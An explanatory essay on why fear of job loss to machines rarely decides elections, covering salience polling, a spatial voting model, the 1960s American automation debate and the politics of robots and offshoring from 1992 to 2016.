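# When Fear of Losing Work to Machines Becomes an Electoral Issue

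## How a worry becomes an electoral issue

Technological displacement is the loss of jobs or tasks to machines or software, whether or not total employment falls. Public fear of it has come in waves: over automated factories in the 1960s, robots in the 2010s, and artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s. Politicians have occasionally tried to win votes on the issue. John F. Kennedy spoke about automation in his 1960 presidential campaign, Andrew Yang built his campaign for the 2020 Democratic nomination around it, and candidates in the US midterm elections of November 2026 argued over AI and jobs. But the issue has seldom decided an election. In the 2020s, fear has also grown of catastrophic AI risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Both fears have trouble becoming electoral issues because people can dread something for years without voting on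 it.

People often confuse worry, salience, party difference and effect on votes. *Worry* is how likely or how bad a person thinks an outcome is. *Salience* is how much attention that person gives the issue and how much it influences their choice. A *party difference* exists when voters can see that the parties take different positions. An *effect on votes* means that some people switch sides, or turn out, because of the issue. Job displacement by machines counts as an electoral issue only when candidates take visibly different positions on it and some people's votes or turnout change as a result.

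A translator who expects software to end her trade within five years may be worried without changing her vote. If she picks her candidate entirely on rents, AI has no salience for her. If she does vote on AI but both candidates promise the same retraining scheme, she has no reason to prefer either on that issue. If the candidates differ, she may already have planned to vote for the one she agrees with. A poll in which most respondents say they are worried about AI measures only that worry, not whether it will affect their votes.

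### What pollsters can measure

Pollsters try to get at salience in three ways, and none of them works very well.

The oldest measure of an issue's salience is Gallup's open question, in use since the 1930s, about the most important problem facing the country. Respondents answer in their own words, so any problem they name has come to mind without prompting. But Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, a 2003 working paper published as an article in 2005, that the question mixes two things. An issue is *important* to people if they care about it and judge politicians by it. It is a *problem* if things are not as they want them. Wlezien treats the answer to Gallup as the issue with the largest product of the two. Suppose a voter gives defence an importance of 0.9 but thinks the country is safe, so its problem score is 0.1 and the product is 0.09. Road repairs score 0.5 on both,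 for a product of 0.25. She tells Gallup that the problem is roads, though defence weighs more in her vote.

Wlezien then estimated how much of the movement in Gallup's figures between 1973 and 2000 came from problems getting better or worse. He used two rough indicators, one for the state of the economy and one for how much Americans disliked Russia. Together they accounted for about 73 per cent of the variation in economic answers, just under 60 per cent in foreign-policy answers and 68 per cent in all other answers. At most, the remainder reflected changes in importance. The exact shares are unreliable because he had only 28 yearly observations, and series that drift over time can track each other by accident. More usefully, he found that answers about one issue moved when a different issue changed. Mentions of problems outside economics and foreign affairs rose sharply in the late 1990s,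 which Wlezien attributes largely to peace and prosperity leading people to name other problems.

Gallup's open question about the most important problem will usually understate fear of displacement. A recession or a war can push displacement off the list while people fear it as much as before; political scientists at Good Authority make the same point about immigration during a pandemic. Job losses that people expect in a few years also score low as a problem today, however much they would matter in a vote. And a worker who fears replacement may answer "jobs" or "the economy" without mentioning machines. The question can also overstate the fear when coverage is heavy. *Measuring issue salience in British elections* (Johns, 2010) found that in 2005 people who knew little about prominent campaign issues still often cited them as most important, presumably because they took the question to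 be about the national agenda rather than about themselves. Rewording the question does little good. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found strikingly similar answers to "most important issue" and "most important problem".

Another method is to have respondents choose from a list of issues the pollster has picked. If AI is on the list, some people who would never have raised it themselves will choose it, and if it isn't, nobody can. If respondents can choose only one issue, the poll also misses any issue that everybody ranks second, and AI could plausibly be one.

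Prompted ratings, in which people mark each issue as very important, somewhat important and so on, avoid that problem but have a worse one. Respondents give up nothing by calling an issue very important, so they say it about nearly every issue. Wlezien reports that such scales give almost no basis for telling issues apart. The American national election surveys tried more careful questions in 1979 and 1980, recording how much each issue mattered to each respondent. In *New Measures of Issue Salience*, Niemi and Bartels (1985) tested whether people gave more weight to the issues they had rated higher when they judged candidates, and found no sign that they did. These data cover only one election, but they are a reason not to assume that people who rate AI as very important will vote on it.

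Wlezien recommends instead estimating from actual votes how much each issue counted. By that standard, the economy, national security and social welfare matter consistently. The method can fail for new issues. If the parties take the same position on AI, votes cannot show how much weight voters would have given it.

### When a difference between parties moves a vote

The standard model of issue voting, the spatial model, makes this gap easy to see. It places voters and parties on a scale for each issue and assumes that people prefer the party closest to them. Its usual form, with squared distances, is

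$$U_i(P) = -\sum_j w_{ij}\,(v_{ij} - p_j)^2$$

Here $U_i(P)$ is the appeal of party $P$ to voter $i$, $v_{ij}$ is the voter's position on issue $j$, $p_j$ is the party's position, and $w_{ij}$ is the salience weight that the voter attaches to the issue. Each voter's weights add up to 1. Appeal is never above zero, and it falls faster and faster as a party moves away. (Wlezien's version also allows plain distances, and adds a term for everything else that draws people to a politician.)

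Suppose there are two issues, each on a scale from 0 to 10. On AI, 0 means strict control and 10 means none. The voter stands at 2, and parties A and B both stand at 4. Each party is two steps away, so each loses 4 (the distance squared) times the weight the voter gives to AI. Because these losses are equal whatever the weight, the issue gives the voter no reason to prefer either party, even if they think about little else.

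Now B moves to 8 on AI. Its squared distance from the voter is 36 against A's 4, which gives A an advantage of 32 times the AI weight. On the economy, the voter stands at 5, A at 7 and B at 6. The squared distances are 4 for A and 1 for B, which gives B an advantage of 3 times the economy weight. The vote depends on how the voter divides attention between the two issues.

| AI weight | Economy weight | A's advantage on AI | B's advantage on the economy | Preferred party |
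|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.20 | 2.70 | A |
| 3/35 (about 0.086) | 32/35 | 2.74 | 2.74 | tie |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.60 | 2.85 | B |

The tipping point is where 32*w* equals 3(1 − *w*), so *w* = 3/35. Giving AI less than a tenth of their attention is enough for this voter to favor A, because the parties are so far apart on AI and so close on the economy. Had B moved only to 5, A's advantage on AI would be 5*w* and the tipping point would rise to 3/8. A wide gap between parties can therefore decide a vote even when the voter cares little about the issue, while a narrow gap can do so only when the voter cares a great deal. In practice, the gap also affects how much attention an issue gets. Hobolt and de Vries (2015) note in *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition* that an issue on which parties agree perfectly is less likely to become important in political debate.

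Worry appears nowhere in the formula. It can matter only by shifting the voter's position or raising the weight.

### Where weights and positions come from

The formula takes both as given. Five bodies of research try to explain them, but their findings about machines do not all agree.

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a domestic problem tends to rise and fall in a pattern he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only experts are alarmed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people believe for a while in a quick solution. Interest declines as they learn what a solution would require and that many of them benefit from things as they are. After that, the problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. Downs thought the cycle was typical of problems that hurt a minority, usually under 15 per cent of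 the population, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and that do not stay exciting. He listed unemployment among his examples.

Job displacement fits this pattern rather well, because few people lose work to machines in any one year and many enjoy cheaper goods. Voters would probably become alarmed after a conspicuous round of layoffs, then lose interest once the remedies turned out to mean higher taxes or slower growth. That loss of interest is less likely if AI takes work from far more than 15 per cent of people, since most voters would then have their own reason to stay interested. Some effects also tend to outlast public interest. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In the policy areas where comparison was possible, such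 activity was on average 66 per cent greater after the peak decade than before it. Agency reorganisation is a crude measure of attention, but these figures suggest that a short scare can leave offices and programmes behind.

Voters may consider which party would handle an issue better, as well as which party's position is closest to their own. Issue ownership is the public's belief that one party is better than the other at handling an issue. In *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, Petrocik (1996) argued that candidates campaign on the issues where they have this advantage, hoping that voters will choose on those grounds. His definition of "handling", quoted by Stubager and Slothuus (2013), is a reputation for being able to resolve a problem that concerns voters, which a party earns through years of attention to it. However, in *Partisan Priorities*, Egan (2013)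 found that American parties neither perform better nor offer more popular policies on the issues they own, though they do pass more laws and spend more money on them.

On this account, fear of machines should stay out of campaigns as long as neither party has a record on it, because neither can count on gaining from the subject. Job losses are slightly different. Petrocik, Benoit and Hansen (2003), in *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, treat the state of the economy as a performance issue, which no party owns permanently and which helps whichever side can claim credit or assign blame. If machines visibly eliminate jobs, the party out of power can blame the governing party for the losses, even without a policy of its own.

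Leaders also shape what voters want. An elite cue is a signal from a party leader, official or other prominent figure that voters use to form an opinion. The classic treatment is John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In Zaller's model, people *receive* messages, *accept* those that do not clash with their existing leanings, and answer pollsters by *sampling* whatever considerations are at the front of their minds. The people most engaged with an issue are the likeliest to hear and understand messages about it, according to a summary by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. Attentive citizens of all parties should therefore move together when leaders agree and split most sharply when leaders disagree. Zaller's chapter on *The mainstream and polarization effects* opens with an example of agreement, President Nixon's wage and price controls of 1971, which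 commentators across the spectrum praised. *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller 2012) presents 2008 survey data in which the well informed were the most consistently partisan on subjects as unrelated as Iraq and abortion.

Fear of machines should therefore cut across parties until their leaders take opposite sides. Supporters of different parties then come to hold different opinions, as they did on climate change, in a process called partisan sorting. Zaller has since decided that his 1992 book claimed too much. He says some attitudes, such as hatred of taxes and fear of communism, resist leaders' influence, and leaders often choose not to fight them. Fear for one's own job is arguably another such attitude. If so, a trusted leader might change what people think of AI regulation without making them less afraid of redundancy.

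Gabriel Lenz's findings are the most discouraging for anyone who hopes to win votes with a policy on AI. *Follow the Leader?* (2012) uses data from several countries to test whether voters moved to the politician who agreed with them after an issue became prominent. They rarely did. More often, they had already picked a politician and then adopted that politician's views. Zaller's summary is that partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it". Performance in office affected voters' judgement much more than policy positions did.

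If the voter in the worked example already favours B and hears B argue for light regulation, Lenz's account implies that she may move from 2 to 7. She is then three steps from A and one from B, so A's advantage of 32 times the AI weight becomes an advantage for B of 8 times that weight. Raising the salience of AI then only strengthens her support for B. A bad economy could still change her vote if she blames the government for it, whether or not machines caused it.

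Politicisation, the process by which parties begin to compete openly over an issue, usually starts at the edges of the party system, with politicians or parties that have little to lose. De Vries and Hobolt (2020), in *Challenger Parties and Populism*, which draws on their book *Political Entrepreneurs*, compare parties to firms. Established parties owe their position to the existing issues and risk dividing their members and voters if they add new ones. An issue entrepreneur, a politician or party that promotes a neglected issue in the hope of winning votes, has no such position to protect. Hobolt and de Vries tested this on European integration in 14 party systems between 1984 and 2006. Parties that were losing under the existing pattern of competition were the most likely to take up the issue, and they did so when they were united on it and thought it would win votes.

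A challenger party's gains last only if bigger rivals cannot copy its position. Positions on immigration and European integration were hard to copy because these issues cut across the left-right divide and threatened to split the large parties. A position on job displacement looks easier to copy because every established party already has a view on the obvious remedies, which are benefits, training, taxes and labour law. A challenger who succeeds with the issue should expect imitators. Copying would be harder if the issue became a dispute about who controls the technology or was tied to hostility to elites.

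*When dimensions collide* (De Vries and Hobolt, 2012) found that parties that pursue this strategy do better in elections. This conflicts with Lenz, since it is difficult to explain if positions hardly move votes. The number of parties may explain part of the disagreement. A voter in a multiparty system can switch to a challenger without crossing to the other side, whereas an American who dislikes her party's position on AI can, in a general election, mostly just vote for the opposing party or stay home.

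## The automation scare in American politics, 1960 to 1966

John F. Kennedy drew his warning about machines from the coalfields of West Virginia, where he spent a month in 1960 while seeking the Democratic presidential nomination. He later said in his *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, United Chemical Workers Convention* that McDowell County was mining more coal than ever, yet more families there were receiving surplus food packages than in any other county in the United States. Mine owners had replaced men with machinery, so a recovery in coal no longer brought back miners' jobs.

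In Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 7 June 1960, Senator John F. Kennedy told a convention of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, that the country stood on the threshold of "the revolution of automation". *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy at the AFL-CIO Convention* (1960) describes car engines that no human hand had touched and warehouses where electronic equipment sorted the stock. Kennedy did not propose to slow automation. He said workers wanted assurance that they would not end up on the scrap heap with the obsolete machines.

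He made seven proposals. He would call a national conference of industrialists and union leaders, and make the installation of new machines a proper subject of collective bargaining. The Department of Labor would advise companies on modernising without undue hardship to their employees, much as the Department of Agriculture already advised farmers. A stronger federal employment service would tell displaced workers about openings across the whole country, since state agencies mostly referred them to jobs nearby. He also wanted much more retraining and a change in unemployment law, because workers who enrolled on a course counted as unavailable for work and lost their benefits. The last proposal was faster economic growth. Without it, he said, the other six could not stop unemployment from rising.

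Kennedy repeated the programme almost unchanged at a Labor Day rally in Flint, a Michigan car-making city, on 5 September, adding a promise to build purchasing power through better minimum-wage and unemployment-benefit laws. In June he had said automation threatened to destroy thousands of jobs, but in the advance text for Flint, *Excerpts of an Address Delivered by Senator John F. Kennedy* (1960), he warned that it threatened "millions of Americans with technological unemployment". He did not endorse the unions' most radical demand, a shorter working week, in either speech.

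He told the chemical workers that modernising industry while keeping full employment was the "No. 1 domestic problem" for the next president, and that the Democrats were the party best equipped to deal with it. He was trying to win his party ownership of an issue on which, by his own account, neither Roosevelt nor Truman had needed a policy.

Kennedy also raised automation outside these mostly friendly audiences. In the *Speech by Senator John F. Kennedy, Fair Grounds, Saginaw, MI* (1960), delivered in Michigan on 14 October, automation came fourth in a seven-point economic programme, after credit, the federal budget and natural resources. He used nearly the same passage in Canton, Ohio, according to a transcript at The American Presidency Project, an online archive. At Saginaw, he gave more time to a remark by Richard Nixon, the vice president and Republican candidate, than to automation.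 Nixon had told businessmen in June that unemployment could not become a significant issue in many people's minds until it passed 4.5 million.

Nixon responded directly to the automation proposals late in the campaign. In *Speech by the Vice President Before the Association of Business Economists*, Nixon (1960) agreed on 20 October that workers affected by automation needed special efforts, but he dismissed Kennedy's top-level conference as a "talkfest" that would do little good because the problems differed so much between industries. He proposed instead that the secretaries of labor and commerce hold working sessions with each critical industry. His statement on unemployment from Wilmington, Delaware, also at The American Presidency Project, left out automation and discussed tax reform, thrift, racial discrimination and "feather-bedding", the practice of keeping workers on jobs that no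 longer need them. The Republican Party (1960) had already promised in its July platform to encourage training for people "dislocated by automation or other economic changes".

On automation itself, the candidates differed mainly over what kind of meeting to hold. They were much further apart on growth. The Republicans rejected "artificial growth forced by massive new federal spending", while Kennedy promised cheaper credit and federal action to put idle men and plants back to work. In the spatial model, the gap on automation was too narrow to decide many votes. A Flint worker who feared the new lathes had good reason to prefer Kennedy, but a neighbour who feared the slump had nearly the same reason.

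According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the shaky economy probably accounted for a substantial part of Kennedy's narrow victory. How much of that effect came from fear of machines is unknown, because no known poll from 1960 shows how many people had automation in mind when they voted. American pollsters have asked about workplace automation since the 1950s but began to study opinion on technological unemployment only in the 1980s, according to GovAI's *Trend across time*, a survey report on attitudes to AI. On the definition used here, automation was a campaign theme in 1960 but not an electoral issue in its own right.

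### Retraining and an advisory committee

Kennedy took office in the last weeks of a ten-month recession. That February, Time's *The Automation Jobless* (1961) put the number out of work at 5.4 million and reported that the new labor secretary, Arthur Goldberg, had set up a group to find out how much of this was due to technology. The state labor director in Illinois blamed automation for most of his 315,000 unemployed. But the magazine conceded that nobody had yet separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the fall in business, and economists would argue over how to do that for the next five years.

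Unemployment reached 7.1 per cent in May. On 25 May, in the speech to Congress now famous for proposing a moon landing, Kennedy asked for a programme to train or retrain several hundred thousand workers over four years, to replace skills "made obsolete by automation and industrial change". This request led to the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962, which made the retraining part of the Flint programme law. The proposal was modest in scale. If "several hundred thousand" meant 400,000, it would have trained about 100,000 people a year, roughly one for every fifty out of work that February.

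Kennedy also had something close to the promised conference of labour and management, a 19-man Advisory Committee on Labor-Management Policy chaired by Goldberg. It submitted a 25-page report on automation on 11 January 1962. Kennedy's *Statement by the President on Receiving Report on Automation* (1962) called the problem "as important as any we face". The committee's recommendations went somewhat beyond his campaign programme. Its members wanted faster growth, retraining, better employment services and financial help for displaced workers, but also public works planned in advance for places that technological unemployment might hit, and suggested considering tax cuts. The tenth and last recommendation was "consideration of possible reductions in basic work periods". Two members dissented, but the White House did not identify them or their objections in its published summary.

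### The shorter week

That tenth item was a weaker version of what the unions wanted. The AFL-CIO campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay, according to a history of the automation debate in the magazine The American Interest. A plant that needs 12,000 hours of labour a week employs 300 people at 40 hours each, or 400 at 30. But if weekly pay stays the same, the plant's wage bill rises by a third, which gives the owner a stronger reason to buy another machine.

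Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers and the best-known union leader on the subject, was unenthusiastic about shorter hours. He doubted that Americans were ready to use the extra leisure "intelligently", and he bargained instead for a guaranteed annual wage. A guaranteed wage weakens the employer's incentive to automate, since replacing a man saves less money if the company still has to pay him. Reuther and other union leaders also thought automation would do more good than harm, because they expected it to remove the dirtiest and dullest factory jobs.

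The shorter week had supporters outside the unions. *Toward Full Employment*, a March 1963 editorial in the student newspaper the Harvard Crimson, endorsed a 35-hour week for industries where the 40-hour week was causing layoffs or featherbedding. If either party had adopted the demand, it could have divided them sharply, because employers and unions wanted opposite things. Kennedy's proposals offended hardly anyone, and because Reuther had doubts about the shorter week, Kennedy was under less pressure to go further.

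### The Triple Revolution

The most radical response to automation came from outside both parties. In March 1964 a group of 35 people, calling themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum written, in their words, out of "foreboding about the nation's future". Dissent's *The Triple Revolution* (1964) names the drafters as W. H. Ferry of the Fund for the Republic, the science publisher Gerard Piel and the economist Robert Theobald. No serving politician signed. The signers included the chemist and peace campaigner Linus Pauling, the socialist leader Norman Thomas, Michael Harrington, who had written a well-known book on American poverty, and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. Bayard Rustin, who had organised the March on Washington, also signed, as did Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin of the left-wing Students for a Democratic Society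 (SDS). The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal added that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so".

The three revolutions were in weapons, in human rights and in what the signers called cybernation, the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which concerned them most. They argued that most people get the money to buy goods by holding a job. As machines produce more with less labour, the workers they displace fall back on small benefits and can buy little. Factories then produce less than they could for lack of customers, and other workers lose their jobs. The signers thought the economy could produce enough to abolish poverty but had no means of distributing what it produced. They therefore called promising jobs to the unemployed "a cruel and dangerous hoax".

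"The Triple Revolution", a 1964 memorandum, noted that productivity per man-hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963. It estimated that more than 8 million people wanted work, twice the official number, because many had given up looking. It also claimed that private industry had provided only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962 through its own efforts. But productivity usually rises quickly as an economy leaves a recession, so three years of fast growth were weak evidence of a revolution. Most of the other figures could be explained equally well by people buying too little, which left employers with no reason to hire.

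The main proposal was an unqualified right to an adequate income for every individual and family, whether or not they worked. For the transition, the signers wanted at least \$2 billion a year of public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, training for an extra 100,000 teachers annually, and higher taxes on excess profits. They opposed slowing technology down but wanted government to use its licensing power to regulate the "speed and direction" of cybernation. They estimated that each \$1 billion of public works would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs, so \$2 billion would employ at most 5 per cent of the people they believed wanted work. Theobald and Boggs objected in a footnote that machines would take any new conventional jobs and that the transition programme suited the old economy of scarcity.

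Lee White, an assistant special counsel, replied for the White House within about two weeks. He thanked the committee, promised thoughtful consideration and pointed to the war on poverty and to a commission on technology that Johnson had asked Congress to create. Life (1964) called the signers "far-out thinkers" and "the Ad Hoc boys". *To get the whole world out of bed*, a conservative critique in Modern Age, summarised the plan as paying people "who do no work". Some allies of the younger signers tried to build a movement among the people the memorandum described. SDS (1964) reported that 150 students had staffed ten community projects in northern cities that summer, organising unemployed people, tenants and mothers on welfare, and that 40 of them stayed on full-time in the autumn. Neither major-party candidate took up a guaranteed income in the 1964 presidential election.

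### Weak demand or the wrong skills

Economists and officials fell into two camps. Both accepted that machines put particular people out of work, but they disagreed about what would happen if the government cut taxes or spent more.

The expansionists thought unemployment was high because people and firms were buying too little. They argued that if total spending rose, employers would hire again until the unemployment rate fell to about 4 per cent, which the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's economic staff, regarded as normal. The structuralists thought automation had changed the kind of worker that employers wanted. They argued that extra spending would create vacancies for engineers and technicians while former miners and assembly workers stayed unemployed, or would create no vacancies at all because companies would spend the money on labour-saving equipment. *The Harvard Crimson*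 made this last argument against Kennedy's proposed tax cut, and reported an estimate by Reuther that the country needed the equivalent of "a new DuPont every week" just to hold employment steady.

For a few years the evidence seemed to support the structuralists. In early 1963 Time reported that unemployment had been at 5 per cent or more for almost two and a half years, even as the stock market and family incomes rose. It also cited a University of Michigan survey that found widespread worry about unemployment. Ben Seligman, a union research director who had signed the Triple Revolution memorandum, wrote in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, that output had recently grown by as much as 6 per cent a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled.

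The two theories predicted different results from a large tax cut, and Congress passed one in early 1964. The figures below come from *Conversable Economist* and from *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, a body Johnson had asked for.

| Date | Unemployment rate (per cent) | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
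| 1960 | 5.6 | Kennedy campaigns on automation |
| May 1961 | 7.1 | Kennedy asks Congress for retraining |
| Early 1964 | 5.4 | Tax cut; Triple Revolution memorandum |
| August 1964 | 5.0 | Johnson signs the commission into law |
| End of 1965 | 4.1 | Commission finishing its work |
| February 1966 | 3.8 | Commission reports |

Unemployment fell by more than a quarter in two years, to below the level that the expansionists had called normal. This should not have happened if machines had made millions of people unemployable. By the end of the period, military orders for the Vietnam War were also creating jobs, which weakens the claim that the tax cut worked by itself. But war orders are another form of demand, so they do not support the claim that higher spending could not put people back to work.

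The structuralists had a stronger case about who suffered. Even in early 1966, after two good years, the country had 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War in 1953. Coal-mining employment had fallen by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, and a low national unemployment rate did not reflect conditions in coal areas such as McDowell County, West Virginia.

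### Johnson's commission

A commission had support in both parties. Jacob Javits, a Republican senator, and Philip Hart, a Democratic one, had put forward proposals in 1963, according to the hearing record in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964). Congress passed the bill on 5 August 1964, and Johnson signed it two weeks later. He appointed the 14 members in December, after the election. They included Reuther, two other union presidents, several industrialists, the civil rights leader Whitney Young, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. Thomas Watson of IBM joined in 1965 after another member died. Because his company made computers, he dissociated himself from every recommendation involving them.

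A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later wrote that the government had appointed the commission "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and noted that only two of its members were economists. In *Confronting Automation*, the historian Andrew Meade McGee writes that the Johnson administration turned to economists for authoritative guidance as an "automation panic" took hold of the press and public.

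In February 1966 the commission rejected both complacency and what it called the "extreme view" that abundant output was about to make jobs obsolete. It measured the pace of change mainly by output per man-hour, which in the private economy had risen by about 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, against 2 per cent in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War. Much of the difference came from farming. Outside agriculture the increase was only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. The commission also drew on a study by Frank Lynn of 20 major innovations, in which the typical delay between a technical discovery and the recognition of its commercial potential had fallen from 30 years before the First World War to nine after the Second. Bringing a product to market took another five years or so, so inventions that would matter by 1975 were probably visible already. The commission concluded that "a sharp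 break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred".

On unemployment the commission took the expansionist side, and set out the reasoning as a piece of growth accounting. Unemployment falls when

$$g_Y > g_P + g_L - g_H$$

where $g_Y$ is the growth rate of total output, $g_P$ that of output per hour, $g_L$ that of the labour force, and $g_H$ the rate at which average working hours are falling. Faster machines raise $g_P$, so output has to grow faster to keep everyone employed. Shorter hours help by raising $g_H$, which is the unions' case for the 30-hour week in one symbol. The commission put productivity growth for the whole economy, government included, at 2.8 per cent a year, expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent, and found hours falling by 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. On those figures, output had to grow by about 4.3 or 4.4 per cent a year just to keep unemployment from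 rising.

That is a demanding target, which is why the commission was not complacent. But it also noted that from 1953 to 1960, when output grew by 2.4 per cent a year and unemployment rose slowly, an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have prevented the rise. A shortfall that small makes it hard to believe that machines were eliminating jobs faster than the economy could replace them. "The basic fact is that technology eliminates jobs, not work", the commissioners wrote. Machines largely determined which workers and towns lost jobs, while the level of demand determined how many people were out of work and for how long.

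The commission rejected the Triple Revolution's diagnosis but proposed some similar remedies. It recommended a guaranteed minimum family income and a programme in which government would be the employer of last resort for the long-term unemployed. It also called for 14 years of free public education, permanent help for families who wanted to leave declining areas, and a national computer system to match people with jobs. The Ad Hoc Committee had wanted incomes for all because it expected jobs to disappear, whereas the commission wanted to help families who could not earn enough in an economy that still had plenty of work.

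Reuther and the two other union presidents, along with Young and Anna Rosenberg Hoffman, signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency. They wrote that the remaining obstacles were "essentially political". Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, both from industry, thought their colleagues had given technology too little credit for American living standards. The disagreement was mild and never became one between Democrats and Republicans.

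### Why the issue disappeared

*The American Interest* describes the debate as ending "almost in an instant" after the commission reported. The obvious explanations are that the government had absorbed the issue into committees and training schemes, that civil rights and Vietnam pushed it aside, and that full employment removed the reason to worry.

The absorption explanation doesn't fit the timing well, at least for the early measures. Kennedy had his advisory committee's report in January 1962 and a retraining law the same year, yet unemployment was still a leading worry in 1963, and the loudest document of the scare appeared in 1964. The training programme was too small to reassure many people, and the *Crimson* was already writing of failed pilot projects. Johnson's commission is a better candidate. He had already asked Congress for it when the Triple Revolution memorandum arrived, so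 the White House could point to the request in its reply. He signed the commission into law in August, and for the eleven weeks before the 1964 election the government could tell anyone worried about automation that experts would study it. Since both parties had backed the commission, neither could easily attack the other for neglecting the subject. This probably helped to keep automation out of the campaign, although there is no evidence that Johnson intended it to. Public attention had already shifted by the time the experts reported, so their findings can't have caused the shift.

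Civil rights is a weaker explanation than it looks. Americans did name race as the most important problem facing the country in 1964, according to Gallup's *Public Opinion on the "4s" Through Recent History* (2014). But in the same year the Triple Revolution memorandum caused a stir and Congress set up the commission, so the public could evidently attend to both subjects. The two also overlapped, and civil rights leaders gave the fear of machines some of its political force. The March on Washington had demanded jobs as well as freedom, and the Ad Hoc Committee argued that automation was hitting black workers hardest.

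Vietnam fits the dates of the automation debate's decline better. It began to appear among the most important problems in Gallup's polls in November 1964, and concern about it grew over the next two years as the debate died. The timing alone does not show that fewer people feared machines. The war both took up public attention and created jobs.

Other polls suggest that by then few people felt personally threatened. In a 1965 Louis Harris survey, quoted in Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, 8 per cent of Americans said they felt threatened by automation at work, and more than three in four said it would make no difference. In a 1966 election survey with a national sample of well over a thousand, 17 people gave answers that the researchers filed under unemployment, retraining or aid to depressed areas, according to ANES's *Most Important Problem 1960*, part of the codebook for the American National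 Election Studies. Comparable figures for 1961 or 1963 do not seem to exist, so the polls show that the issue's salience was low at the end of the scare but not how high it had been at the start.

Falling unemployment best explains why the alarm faded. It was loudest in 1961, 1963 and early 1964, when unemployment was above 5 per cent, and faded as the rate fell towards 4. *The New York Review of Books* recalled that automation was "the topic of the day" in August 1964, when the economy was already booming but 5 per cent were still out of work. People seem to have judged the threat by unemployment rather than economic growth. This differed somewhat from the issue-attention cycle, in which the public loses interest on learning what a solution would cost, because unemployment fell before anyone had to pay for an income floor or a job guarantee.

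Yet full employment cannot explain why automation did not return as a political issue once jobs became scarce again. According to *The American Interest*, automation did its serious damage to factory work in the years after the 1973–74 recession, when hardly anyone was still debating it. When factory jobs disappeared, politicians found it easier to blame Japan.

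## Offshoring and robots in American elections, 1992 to 2016

By the autumn of 1992 the argument over American factory jobs had shifted from Japan to Mexico. Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire running for president as an independent, said in a televised debate that the proposed North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) would make a "giant sucking sound" as jobs went south. President George H. W. Bush had negotiated the agreement, and Bill Clinton, the Democratic candidate, backed it provided there were further deals on labour and the environment. With both main parties in favour, Perot was the only major candidate against it, the usual opening for an issue entrepreneur. He won about 19 per cent of the vote, more than any candidate outside the two main parties since 1912. But he campaigned at least as hard on the federal deficit, so his vote share is a poor measure of how many people voted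 against trade.

In 2016 Donald Trump, then seeking the Republican nomination, used one factory to make the same case. Carrier, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, had announced in February that it would move its Indianapolis furnace production to Mexico, and a worker's video of the announcement spread online. Trump promised at rallies to tax the company's imports. After he won, he and Mike Pence, the governor of Indiana and vice-president-elect, announced that Carrier would keep several hundred of the jobs, with help from state tax breaks. Greg Hayes, who ran Carrier's parent company, then told CNBC that the firm would invest in automating the plant, which would eventually mean fewer jobs there. The loss of jobs to Mexico had been a campaign issue for most of a year, but the loss of jobs to automation at the same plant never became one.

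Offshoring, or moving production to other countries, probably eliminates fewer American jobs than automation does, as Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc point out in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*. Yet candidates hardly discussed automation in 2016. Hillary Clinton was the only major candidate to acknowledge the problem, and her campaign website mentioned it six times in the whole election cycle. Trump "barely mentioned technology at all", according to Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*. Few voters raised it either. When the American National Election Studies asked people that year to name the country's most important problem in their own words, three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. A Pew survey in 2017 found 72 per cent of Americans worried about a future in which computers and robots can do more human jobs, but the candidates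 in 2016 had not offered voters contrasting positions on the issue.

### Robots, Chinese imports and turnout

Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, found that trade and robots did similar damage to household incomes but had different effects on voting, so greater income losses from trade do not seem to explain the difference.

They compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that each form one local labour market, across the elections of 2000, 2008 and 2016. Nobody counts the robots in each zone, so they estimated robot exposure from the industries in which people there worked:

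$$E_c = \sum_i l_{c,i}\left(\frac{R_{i,1}-R_{i,0}}{L_i} - g_i\,\frac{R_{i,0}}{L_i}\right)$$

Here $l_{c,i}$ is the share of zone $c$'s workers employed in industry $i$ in 1990, $R_{i,0}$ and $R_{i,1}$ are the numbers of robots in that industry nationally at the start and end of the period, $L_i$ is the industry's workforce in 1990, and $g_i$ is the growth in its output. The last term removes the robots an industry would have bought just because its output grew. Suppose car plants employ 10 per cent of a zone's workers, the national car industry adds five robots per thousand workers, and its output stays flat. Then the zone's exposure rises by 0.5 robots per thousand workers, which is about one standard deviation in their data. They measured exposure to Chinese imports the same way, using the rise in imports per worker instead of the rise in robots.

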